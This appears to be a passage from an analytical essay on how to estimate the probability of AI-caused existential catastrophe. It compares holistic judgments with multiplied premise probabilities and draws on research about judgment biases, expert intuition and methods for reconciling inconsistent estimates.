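Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, proposed a different explanation in 1994. According to their support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the judged probability is the described event's share of the total support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind:

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for not-A)

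Unpacking a description into its components draws attention to them and increases the description's support, even though the possibilities it covers stay the same. Suppose that "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If mentioning engineered diseases, cyberattacks and a gradual loss of control doubles the support for catastrophe, the judged probability rises to 18%. If mentioning several ways humanity might stay safe doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe" instead, the judged probability falls to 5%.

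Support theory also explains why people's separate estimates for several mutually exclusive events usually add up to more than their estimate of the probability that any of them will happen. Costello and Watts show that noise has the same effect. In their model, with n events, the sum exceeds the single estimate by (n − 1)d on average. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to AI catastrophe with a probability of 0.5% each, and d is only 2%. On average, a person would put the total risk at about 7% if asked directly, but at about 25% if they added up separate estimates for each route. The true probability is 5%, so the direct estimate is closer in this case.

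Under support theory, describing a single event in more detail should raise people's estimates of its probability, whereas under the noise model it should make no difference, because the event's probability is the same.

### One AI survey, four wordings

The 2023 survey of AI researchers comes close to testing this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each participant one of three questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Participants also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

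| Question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect of AI that surpasses humans | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

A catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. Yet answers to the question about control had a higher mean and twice the median. With samples this large, the difference between the means is unlikely to be chance, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same two medians. Support theory may explain the difference, since the question names a cause. Or some people may have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control.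 The doubled median also exaggerates the effect, because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points and left the median unchanged. The researchers may have thought that nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

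The mean answer across the three extinction questions was 16.6%, but almost the same group of people gave "extremely bad" effects a mean of only 9.0%. One would expect the second figure to be at least as high, because it covers other terrible outcomes as well as extinction and assumes that very advanced AI exists. But that question required people to divide 100% among several outcomes, from very good to very bad, so partition dependence would pull them toward a small equal share for each outcome instead of toward 50%. Both medians are about 5%, so the difference comes mainly from people who gave high answers to the extinction questions.

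Questions about a single premise have the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other participants when machines would be able to do every occupation better, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The first premise of a decomposed estimate with a 2070 deadline could therefore get a high or a low probability depending on its wording.

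Fixed answer ranges may also affect estimates. The median answer in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was the middle range, 40% to 60%, though the survey differed from the researchers' survey in other ways too.

### Asking about tiny probabilities

By far the largest effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked the public about very small risks. The institute's research director describes the test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median probability of 2% that AI causes human extinction by 2100. After the researchers showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30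 million.

That is a 600,000-fold drop, or about 13 units of log-odds, which is more than twice the 5.3-unit gap between the institute's concerned and sceptical groups.

The lower number is not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about the institute's tournament, suspected anchoring, a pull toward numbers that a person has just seen. The second version also used odds instead of percentages. One reader expected the examples to matter more than this change, and another thought the effect would persist with very few examples.

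Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about one in 50,000. A single guess is weak evidence, but questions like this have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which formats make people more accurate. An early experiment with a few hundred people suggested that some formats improve accuracy.

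Without examples, people may use percentages to express a mood. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at about 15%. Another of the institute's posts, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes how people tend to ignore very unlikely events until somebody asks about them, and then give them too much weight.

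As of the September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the two formats on superforecasters or AI experts. The effect is probably smaller for people who have thought about the subject and are used to numbers. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and took this as a sign that examples of rare events would not lower those estimates drastically. But even a shift one tenth as large in log-odds would lower an estimate of 5% to 1.4%.

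Multiplying premises avoids part of this problem. Carlsmith gives each of his premises a probability between 40% and 95%, where percentages work well and nobody has to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. This advantage disappears if someone thinks one of the premises is extremely unlikely, as Thorstad did.

### Which errors raise the AI figure

Most of these errors can make a holistic estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe too high or too low, and researchers have measured only some of them on questions about AI.

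| Error | Effect on a holistic AI estimate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the chance that several things all happen | Raises it if the person imagines a chain of events leading to catastrophe, lowers it if they imagine one leading to safety | Spinners, landfill risks |
| Underestimating the chance that at least one thing happens | Lowers it if there are many separate routes to catastrophe | Spinners |
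| Noisy memory | Raises it if the true risk is below 50%, lowers it if above | Weather |
| Naming a cause of the catastrophe | Raises it | AI researchers |
| Dividing 100% among many outcomes | Lowers it | AI researchers |
| Giving percentages without examples of rare events | Raises it if the true risk is tiny | The public, on AI extinction |
| Having no past cases to remember | Lowers it | Floods |

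The last row comes from Yudkowsky, who argues that people may underestimate the probability of extinction because it has never happened. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen.

Despite these errors, a holistic estimate can be more accurate than the product of the premises. Suppose Soares's three probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% were exactly right, so the true risk was 77%. With the same 5% noise as in the example based on Carlsmith's premises, a direct estimate would average 74%, and the product of the three noisy premises would average 67%. A person would then be right to raise the product toward their holistic estimate.

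## Whether holistic estimates capture evidence no one can state

Someone whose holistic estimate stays well above the product of their premises' probabilities may know something that the premises leave out, and they may not be able to explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

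Tacit evidence is information that affects a person's judgment but that the person cannot put into words. Anyone who judged the babies only by the published signs would have missed it. People disagree about whether an overall sense of the danger from AI contains anything comparable, and whether a premise-by-premise estimate would leave it out.

### Where intuition enters a decomposed estimate

A premise-by-premise estimate still depends on intuition, because someone has to choose the premises and assign each one a probability. Tacit evidence can influence both steps. In a holistic estimate, it can also influence the judgment of the overall probability directly.

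Carlsmith used intuition both to choose his premises and to assign their probabilities. He chose premises that divide his uncertainty into "chunks" that feel roughly right to him. For the premise about incentives, he had to judge which tasks need an AI that makes plans, and he was wary of his own feeling that certain tasks obviously do. An engineer with a good intuition for what simpler systems can do could use that intuition to estimate the premise's probability, even without being able to explain it.

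How much a hunch should change the estimate depends on what it is evidence for. Suppose someone would be twice as likely to have a hunch if Carlsmith's third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, were true than if it were false. The hunch then doubles the odds of that premise, raising its probability from 40% to 57% and the product of all the premises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If they would instead be twice as likely to have the hunch in a world heading for catastrophe as in any other, it doubles the odds of catastrophe itself, raising the 5.1% to 9.8%. A person who can't say what the hunch is about can't tell which calculation is right, and making both adjustments gives 14% but counts the hunch twice. Carlsmith says he tried to "hazily incorporate" some general doubts into his numbers, so a reader who lowers his 5% because of the same doubts may also be counting them twice.

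One reader of Carlsmith's draft doubted that six numbered steps were a good way to reach an insight. The reader preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's approach of examining a single argument from many sides to see whether it holds together, and thought that a chain of probabilities lumps together parts of several different worldviews. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also makes its case in several steps, and that leaving out the probabilities only makes the size of the risk unclear. He added that consistency is a weak test, because it is consistent to claim that someone who has always been wrong will be right this time.

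### Evidence that fits no single premise

Some evidence is easy to state but hard to assign to a premise. Carlsmith gives two examples, both doubts about his own argument that don't concern one premise more than the others. He has a sense that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He also talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it, which probably distorts his views in ways he cannot fully correct.

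The commenter who thought the world looks like one heading for catastrophe had a similar kind of evidence but drew the opposite conclusion. An impression like this is evidence only if the world is more likely to look this way when a catastrophe is coming than when one is not. If the world is 1.5 times as likely to look this way when a catastrophe is coming, an estimate of 5% should rise to about 7%. To raise the estimate from 5% to 50%, it would have to be 19 times as likely.

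Carlsmith described evidence that would raise his estimate without bearing on any particular premise. One example was agreement on a much higher figure among a community of experts as well established as climate scientists, with equally good models. Another was a group with a record of correctly predicting such catastrophes decades in advance.

The commenter asked what additional evidence people would expect to see if catastrophe were likely. Another participant suggested that people would pursue money and power more single-mindedly, that planes would crash more often, and that a nuclear war would have followed the Second World War. These suggestions are about how strongly intelligent agents seek power and how well people coordinate, which both matter to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises. So part of an overall impression may fit the premises once someone spells it out.

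Trust in other people's judgment is harder to break down in this way. It is the basis of the two-premise argument that Carlsmith sketched in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2070 a 65% chance, and gives Yudkowsky and his colleagues a 20% chance of being right about the danger. If AGI arrives, this person puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% if the researchers are right and 3% if they are wrong. The total is:

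0.65 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 0.13

This 13% estimate can reflect any evidence the researchers have but can't explain. But almost nine tenths of it comes from the case in which they are right, so it depends heavily on the 20%. The two premises also contain no smaller claims for a critic to examine.

One reason to trust these researchers is that they have thought about the subject longer than most people. But people who think a catastrophe is likely are more likely to work on preventing one. Suppose the true risk is 10%, a thousand people estimate it with random errors, and only those who put it above 20% go to work on it. Everyone in the field will then overstate the risk, however carefully they think. On the other hand, the first people to enter the field may be those who are quickest to notice warning signs, which would make their estimates better than other people's. A participant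 in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft raised both possibilities and concluded that it isn't clear whether to correct the researchers' estimates up or down.

### A test of added predictive value

Forecasters can test whether holistic estimates capture evidence that decomposed ones miss by making both kinds of estimate for many questions that will eventually be answered. The holistic estimates capture such evidence if predictions that use both are more accurate than predictions that use only the decomposed estimates.

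Suppose a forecaster considers 200 planned product launches, each of which needs a working prototype, a supplier and a regulator's approval. The probabilities of these three premises multiply to 20% for every launch. The forecaster's holistic estimates are 10% for half the launches and 40% for the other half.

| | Product of the premises | Holistic estimate | Launches that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
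| First 100 | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Other 100 | 20% | 40% | 28% |

The holistic estimates separate likelier launches from less likely ones, which the products could not do. They would have added nothing if 20% of the launches in each half had happened. Yet on their own they are slightly less accurate than the products, with a Brier score of 0.161 against 0.160. A forecaster who used this record to correct the holistic estimates to 12% and 28% would score 0.154. So the less accurate of two methods can still contain useful information.

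The test works only if the forecaster reaches the holistic estimate without multiplying the probabilities of the premises. Most of the superforecasters apparently did multiply them when they worked with Carlsmith's premises. Even without multiplication, a positive result would not prove that the forecaster has tacit evidence. If the premise estimates contain random error, almost any second judgment will improve predictions by averaging some of it out. A fair test would also have the forecaster estimate the premises again, and check whether the holistic estimates improve predictions more than the products of these new estimates do.

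### Formulas and expert judges

Research on hiring and university admissions comes close to this test. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. In each sample, experts used information such as test scores and interviews to predict how well people would do, and a formula made the same prediction from similar information. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

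| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas did better even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants. The advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for formulas that fit chance patterns in the data. Before that correction, the experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students whose results correlated 0.74 with faculty ratings and 0.54 with the formula's predictions.

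As the product launches show, the less accurate method may still add information. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research that measured how much experts add to a formula. Suppose two applicants have the same scores, but an expert rates one of them higher. If applicants rated higher in this way tend to do better, the expert has noticed something the formula missed. Researchers take the parts of the expert's judgment and of the outcome that the listed information does not explain, and measure the correlation between them. It is usually zero or very small, so experts mostly add noise when they depart from a formula.

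A 1970 study by Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe, shows how much this noise can matter. In the study, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients, whose diagnoses were already known, was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician, estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since each model used only the clinician's own weights, its advantage must have come from applying them consistently. Carlsmith's estimate, which varies with his mood, seems to contain similar noise.

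But the clinicians judged test profiles, so the study could not detect anything they might have noticed by meeting a patient. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a broader review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. They did better in 63 studies and worse in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

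These findings support using arithmetic to combine judgments, but they are weaker evidence for multiplying the probabilities of premises about AI. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula requires a body of similar cases and confidence in the list of variables, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. The formulas in these studies were also mostly weighted sums or averages, which Kuncel and colleagues describe as robust to changes in the weights. A product is much more sensitive to a single bad input. Changing the probability of Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 0.1%, the figure Thorstad gave, makes the total 400 times smaller.

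### Rating the parts and rating the whole

Other experiments compared two kinds of human rating rather than comparing people with formulas. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to have reviewers rate proposals part by part because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. In response, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) tested it in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. In the first experiment, people rated convention presentations either with one overall score or with a score on each of five criteria. Those who scored the criteria agreed with one another more closely in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

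Raters can agree without being accurate. Combining scores on five criteria removes some random error. But a rater who notices a serious flaw that none of the criteria covers will give an overall score that differs from everyone else's, which reduces agreement even though that score may be the most accurate.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports later studies in which people evaluated colleges and job applicants. In the two college studies, ratings of separate components followed the listed facts about each option more closely than overall ratings did. A holistic judge who used good information from outside the list would score worse on this measure, so it cannot show that such information is worthless.

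The third study, on job applicants, tested whether people like overall ratings because these make it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria. Rating the components generally led people to distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant information. Participants in all three studies still preferred overall ratings. A holistic estimate of AI catastrophe can similarly reflect a researcher's tacit knowledge, a wish to agree with friends, or a dislike of AI companies, and nobody can tell from the number which of these influenced it.

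### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman studied how intuition fails and Klein studied experts whose intuition works, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not, because stock prices already reflect any useful public information.

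Kahneman and Klein also include long-term political forecasting among the fields where expert intuition is unreliable. In Philip Tetlock's research, experts' long-range predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Intuition about AI catastrophe as a whole seems even less likely to be reliable, since it has never happened and nobody has had feedback on predicting it. The reliability of intuition varies more across the separate premises.

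| Carlsmith's premise | Possible cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | Trends in AI progress | Regular |
| 2. Strong incentives | What companies build and customers buy | Regular |
| 3. Alignment much harder | Behaviour of existing systems | Fast for existing systems, none for much more capable ones |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | Smaller AI incidents, accidents with other technologies | Sparse |
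| 5. Permanent disempowerment | No past cases | None |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Mostly a question of values | None |

People can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a researcher who has trained many AI models may have a reliable sense of how the next one will misbehave, but no special ability to judge whether humanity could regain control from a much more capable one. If so, the researcher's intuition is more useful for estimating the third premise than for judging the whole. But this does not make the product of the premises' probabilities trustworthy, because the numbers for the last premises are also intuitions without feedback.

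Strong confidence is not a sign that someone meets the two conditions. Confidence depends largely on how well a person's information fits together, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A researcher who mainly discusses AI risk with people who already agree can also get false confirmation.

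### Judging the whole last

Some evidence suggests that an overall judgment can improve predictions if people make it after scoring the relevant factors separately. In 1956, Kahneman found that interviewers in the Israeli army were poor at predicting which recruits would do well. He had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which Kahneman wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the average of the six scores predicted performance better than the interviewers' earlier intuitive ratings. An intuitive rating made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

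One would expect this result if the delayed intuition contained extra evidence, although the article doesn't give the size of the improvement. The interviewers had met the recruits, so they could have noticed things that the six scores didn't cover. The delayed rating may also have helped just by adding one more judgment to the average.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned this into a procedure for business decisions called the Mediating Assessments Protocol. A company considering a takeover, for example, first lists the key questions, such as how much money the merger would save and how good the other company's managers are. People then rate how strongly the facts on each question favour the deal, without letting one rating influence another. Board members look at all the ratings together before they discuss or judge the deal as a whole. One of the main purposes, Kahneman said in an interview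 carried by the NZ Herald, is "basically to delay intuition". There is little evidence so far for the procedure itself. A venture capital firm that adopted it believes it has made several better decisions, but measuring the effect will take years.

The protocol advises against fixed weights for the ratings, partly because the criteria may interact. For premises, the chain rule determines how to combine their probabilities. A forecaster whose delayed judgment differs from the product should therefore be able to say what kind of reason they have, such as an omitted route to catastrophe or evidence about the whole, even if they can't put the evidence into words. The premises also can't be as separate as the six traits, because the forecaster has to judge each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

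Calculating the product first could distort the final judgment through anchoring. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which an interviewer asks some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. They expect the two groups' later estimates of the average price to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. A forecaster who has just calculated 5% may likewise give an overall estimate close to 5%. Forecasters could avoid this by making the overall judgment after estimating all the premises but before multiplying them.

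### Opposite impressions of the same world

People who trust their overall impression can argue that it reflects years of experience that a list of premises may leave out. The nurses knew more than the textbooks, and the army interviewers' intuition improved predictions that already used six sensible scores. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi gave about a 10% chance that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky argues that what physicists already knew made chain reactions the natural expectation, and that Fermi had no good reason to go so low. The commenter's feeling could be a similarly sound judgment of where AI is heading.

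But Yudkowsky chose that example knowing how it turned out, and the case for a higher figure rested on physics that people could state and check. Nobody can check an impression that no one can explain, and impressions of AI conflict. The world looks to the commenter like one heading for catastrophe, while the same catastrophe feels to Carlsmith like "a very specific way things could go", and therefore unlikely. If both feelings come from tacit evidence, at least one of them is misleading, and neither person's confidence shows which. The hiring studies also suggest that most unexplained departures from a formula are noise, even among experts who get far more feedback than forecasters of AI catastrophe.

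Researchers could try to make some of this evidence explicit by interviewing AI researchers as they did the nurses. They would ask about particular occasions when someone's view changed and what that person had noticed just before, rather than why the person is worried or calm. Any cue they found could become a new premise or change the number for an old one. But the nurses' cues were about infections that blood tests later confirmed. For AI, researchers could check a cue only against smaller events, such as whether it predicts which models will deceive their users, and a cue that passed might still fail to predict a catastrophe.

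## Combining the two figures when they disagree

Someone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe both ways, for the same event by the same date, may get two different numbers and be unable to tell which is closer to the truth. Discarding one wastes any information it contains. In 1978, Lindley and colleagues worked out how to combine such figures. Their method adjusts every figure slightly until they are all consistent, changing the least reliable ones most.

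### Estimating an opinion or estimating the world

Lindley and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying opinion, which they assume is coherent, from the probabilities the person states, which contain random error. They describe two ways to use the stated probabilities.

Their internal approach estimates the person's own coherent opinion. In its simplest form, it finds the set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the stated ones. In the example of two days of rain, the forecaster's inconsistent 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 would become about 0.35, 0.77 and 0.27, so that the first two multiply to the third.

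In the external approach, an observer treats the stated probabilities as data about the world. Suppose a meteorologist always says 0.6 before a rainy day and 0.4 before a dry one. An observer who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6, although the meteorologist is not. In a less extreme case, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.3 that it won't, which implies 0.7 that it will. The internal approach gives 0.65. An observer who started at 50% and thinks fairly well of the forecaster's judgment might reach 0.77, which is higher than both of the forecaster's figures.

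The external approach can correct a forecaster's habitual bias, but the observer needs to know what probabilities the forecaster tends to give when such events are coming and when they are not. Nobody has that information for AI catastrophe. The internal approach needs only a view about how large the random errors are, so it is the practical choice here. Its result is a more consistent version of the forecaster's opinion, and it will still be wrong if that opinion is wrong.

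Lindley and colleagues anticipated the objection that people could simply resolve their inconsistencies however seems best to them. They accepted that this would often work, but thought a formal model was useful because it shows what someone has to know to resolve an inconsistency rationally, above all how reliable each judgment is and whether the judgments share errors.

### Combining a direct figure with a product

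The simplest case that resembles an AI estimate is an event A that can happen only if X is true. A person gives a direct probability d for A, a probability x for X, and a conditional probability a for A if X is true. The person has estimated the probability of A twice, as d and as a × x.

If all three judgments have independent errors with variance s², the direct figure has variance s². The product's variance follows the same rule as in the earlier example of two premises at 90%:

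Variance of the product ≈ (a² + x²)s²

The most precise weighted average gives each figure a weight in inverse proportion to its variance. The direct figure therefore gets a weight of 1 and the product gets 1/(a² + x²). Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight and rearranging gives:

reconciled figure = d + (ax − d) / (1 + a² + x²)

Lindley and colleagues illustrate this with a man who puts his chance of dying of cancer at 0.35, his chance of ever developing it at 0.40, and his chance of dying of it if he does at 0.70. The product is 0.28, and the formula gives:

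0.35 + (0.28 − 0.35) / (1 + 0.49 + 0.16) = 0.31

The reconciled figure is about 2.5 times as precise as the direct one, where precision means the inverse of the variance.

For an AI example, suppose someone directly puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.20. They also give a probability of 0.5 that alignment is very hard, and 0.2 that a catastrophe follows if it is. The product is 0.10, and the formula gives:

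0.20 + (0.10 − 0.20) / (1 + 0.04 + 0.25) = 0.12

The product's variance is 0.29 times the direct figure's, so the product gets 78% of the weight. The premise probabilities also rise, from 0.5 to about 0.52 and from 0.2 to about 0.24.

This assumes that a catastrophe is impossible unless alignment is very hard. If the person gives a 4% chance of catastrophe when alignment turns out easier, the decomposed figure rises from 0.10 to 0.12. A longer version of the formula, which Lindley and colleagues derive from the law of total probability, then gives a reconciled figure of about 0.15. The reconciled figure rises by more than the decomposed one because the extra judgment brings its own error, so the decomposed figure gets less weight. Anyone combining two figures should add the missing routes to catastrophe first, because otherwise the formula treats a real difference between two events as a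 mistake.

### How the weights depend on the errors

The product got most of the weight because the formula assumed that every judgment had an error of the same size in percentage points. The result is different if the errors are assumed to be equal in log-odds, as Lindley and colleagues prefer for small probabilities.

Near a probability p, a small error in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. If all the judgments have equal errors in log-odds, the variances in the AI example, as multiples of the variance in log-odds, are:

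Direct figure, near 0.10: (0.10 × 0.90)² = 0.0081

Product: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8)² + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.0089

The two figures are now about equally reliable, and the combined estimate is about 0.15 instead of 0.12. The comparison uses a probability near 0.10 for both figures because they are estimates of the same quantity. Using 0.20 for the direct figure would roughly triple its variance and so give it less weight merely because it is higher.

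The choice matters more when there are more premises. The table combines a direct estimate of 20% with Carlsmith's product of 5.1%, assuming the error in the direct estimate is unrelated to the errors in the premises.

| Errors in the judgments | Weight on the product | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in percentage points, independent | 95% | 6% |
| Equal in log-odds, independent | 47% | 11% |
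| Equal in log-odds, shared by all six premises | 16% | 16% |

The same two estimates can yield anything from 6% to 16%, and the formula does not determine which row applies. The first row is hard to believe for a risk this small, and excluding it narrows the range to 11% to 16%.

The person making the estimates could also supply the weights. Lindley and colleagues asked a subject to give a range around each probability, and took a wider range to mean a less reliable judgment. In the two-premise example, suppose the person thinks the direct 20% could reasonably be from 5% to 54%, but gives ranges of only 40% to 60% for alignment being hard and 10% to 36% for a catastrophe if it is. The product would get about 81% of the weight, and the combined figure would be about 11%. But these ranges are judgments too, and Connolly and Dean's programming students gave ranges that were far too narrow.

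### Errors that both figures share

The same person produces both figures, often on the same day and after reading the same books, so their errors are probably related. If two estimates each have variance s² and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

Variance of their average = (1 + r)s² / 2

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 10%, because the estimates share most of their error and averaging cannot cancel the shared part. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging would cut the variance in half.

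Lindley and colleagues show the same effect with an energy crisis. A person directly estimates its probability as 0.7, but also gives it 0.5 if new methods of using solar power appear and 0.8 if they do not. Everyone agrees that the chance of new methods is one half, so the conditional estimates imply 0.65. Reconciling this with the direct estimate gives 0.67. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the reconciled figure is three times as precise as the direct one. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is still 0.67 but is only 50% more precise than the direct one.

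They concluded that correlations usually have little effect on the reconciled figure itself. The effect can be large, however, when one estimate is much more reliable than the other. In the AI example with equal errors in percentage points, the typical error in the product is 54% as large as the typical error in the direct figure. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.54, the best weight for the direct figure is zero, because including it would only add noise. With equal errors in log-odds, the two figures are about equally reliable, and a correlation would hardly change the reconciled figure.

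Bias is a harder problem than correlated noise. Suppose the right answer is 5%, but general pessimism raises a person's holistic estimate to 20% and the product of their premise estimates to 10%. Every weighted average of the two lies between 10% and 20%, so combining them is worse than using the product alone. A smaller calculated variance would make the person more confident without making them more accurate.

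Averaging does best when the true value lies between the two estimates, a case that *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls bracketing. If the true value is 12%, estimates of 20% and 10% are off by 8 and 2 points, or 5 on average, while their midpoint of 15% is off by 3. If the true value is 5%, the estimates are off by 15 and 5 points, and the midpoint is off by 10, the same as their average error.

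Holistic judgments can be too high, as with the spinners, and poor conditioning can make a product too low, so there is some reason to expect bracketing in AI estimates. But a person who has overlooked a major obstacle or route to catastrophe has probably overlooked it in both estimates.

### Evidence from averaging one person's estimates

Many experiments have tested whether people become more accurate by averaging their own estimates, an effect psychologists call the wisdom of the inner crowd. The largest test used a Dutch casino chain's competition, in which people competed for €100,000 each year by guessing how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from three years of the competition and found that the average of a person's first two guesses was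 more accurate than either guess.

Averaging several guesses from one person improved accuracy modestly. Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging single guesses from two people, because a person's guesses all share that person's bias. Bias varied between people about twice as much as one person's guesses varied at random.

Averaging two guesses seemed to help more when players waited between them. It reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% for guesses made at the same time and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. The players chose when to guess, so something other than the delay could explain part of this difference, and one replication of an earlier laboratory study found no benefit from waiting.

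The results for probabilities are weaker. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000), 64 volunteers judged statements about which of two American cities had more people, then judged them again later. The Brier score was 0.252 for single estimates, 0.250 for the average of one person's two estimates, and 0.234 for the average of two people's. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. One person's two estimates correlated at 0.66, so they had fairly little independent error for averaging to cancel.

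In *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues reanalysed these data along with two other experiments and found that averaging consistently improved people's scores. The two conclusions are compatible because an improvement can be consistent but very small. Picking the more confident of the two judgments usually made scores worse, which is a reason against keeping whichever estimate of AI catastrophe is further from 50%.

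In their own experiment, Litvinova and colleagues told some people to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again from that perspective. Others simply answered a second time. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.77 with the instructions and 0.85 without them, and averaging the two answers probably helped the first group slightly more. Estimating AI risk both holistically and premise by premise may have a similar advantage over asking the same question twice, since each method directs attention to different considerations.

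The closest evidence on mixing methods comes from *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, which studied how well experts judged correlations between quantities. Averaging one expert's answers from different methods improved accuracy, although each extra method helped less than the one before. Adding experts generally helped much more. A forecaster with a 20% holistic estimate and a 10% premise-by-premise estimate may therefore learn more by asking another careful person for estimates than by adjusting the weights on their own two.

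People often prefer to choose one of their estimates rather than average them. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in their review *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, report that people have some ability to tell which of their estimates is better, but not enough to beat the average. They also note that some studies found no benefit from averaging.

Making probabilities coherent can also improve accuracy when the judge has made no direct estimate of the whole. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, given 12 clues and statistics about each tribe. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. Some of that reduction came from averaging different people's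 answers, which someone working alone cannot do. Training analysts in a step-by-step method for comparing hypotheses did not make them more accurate.

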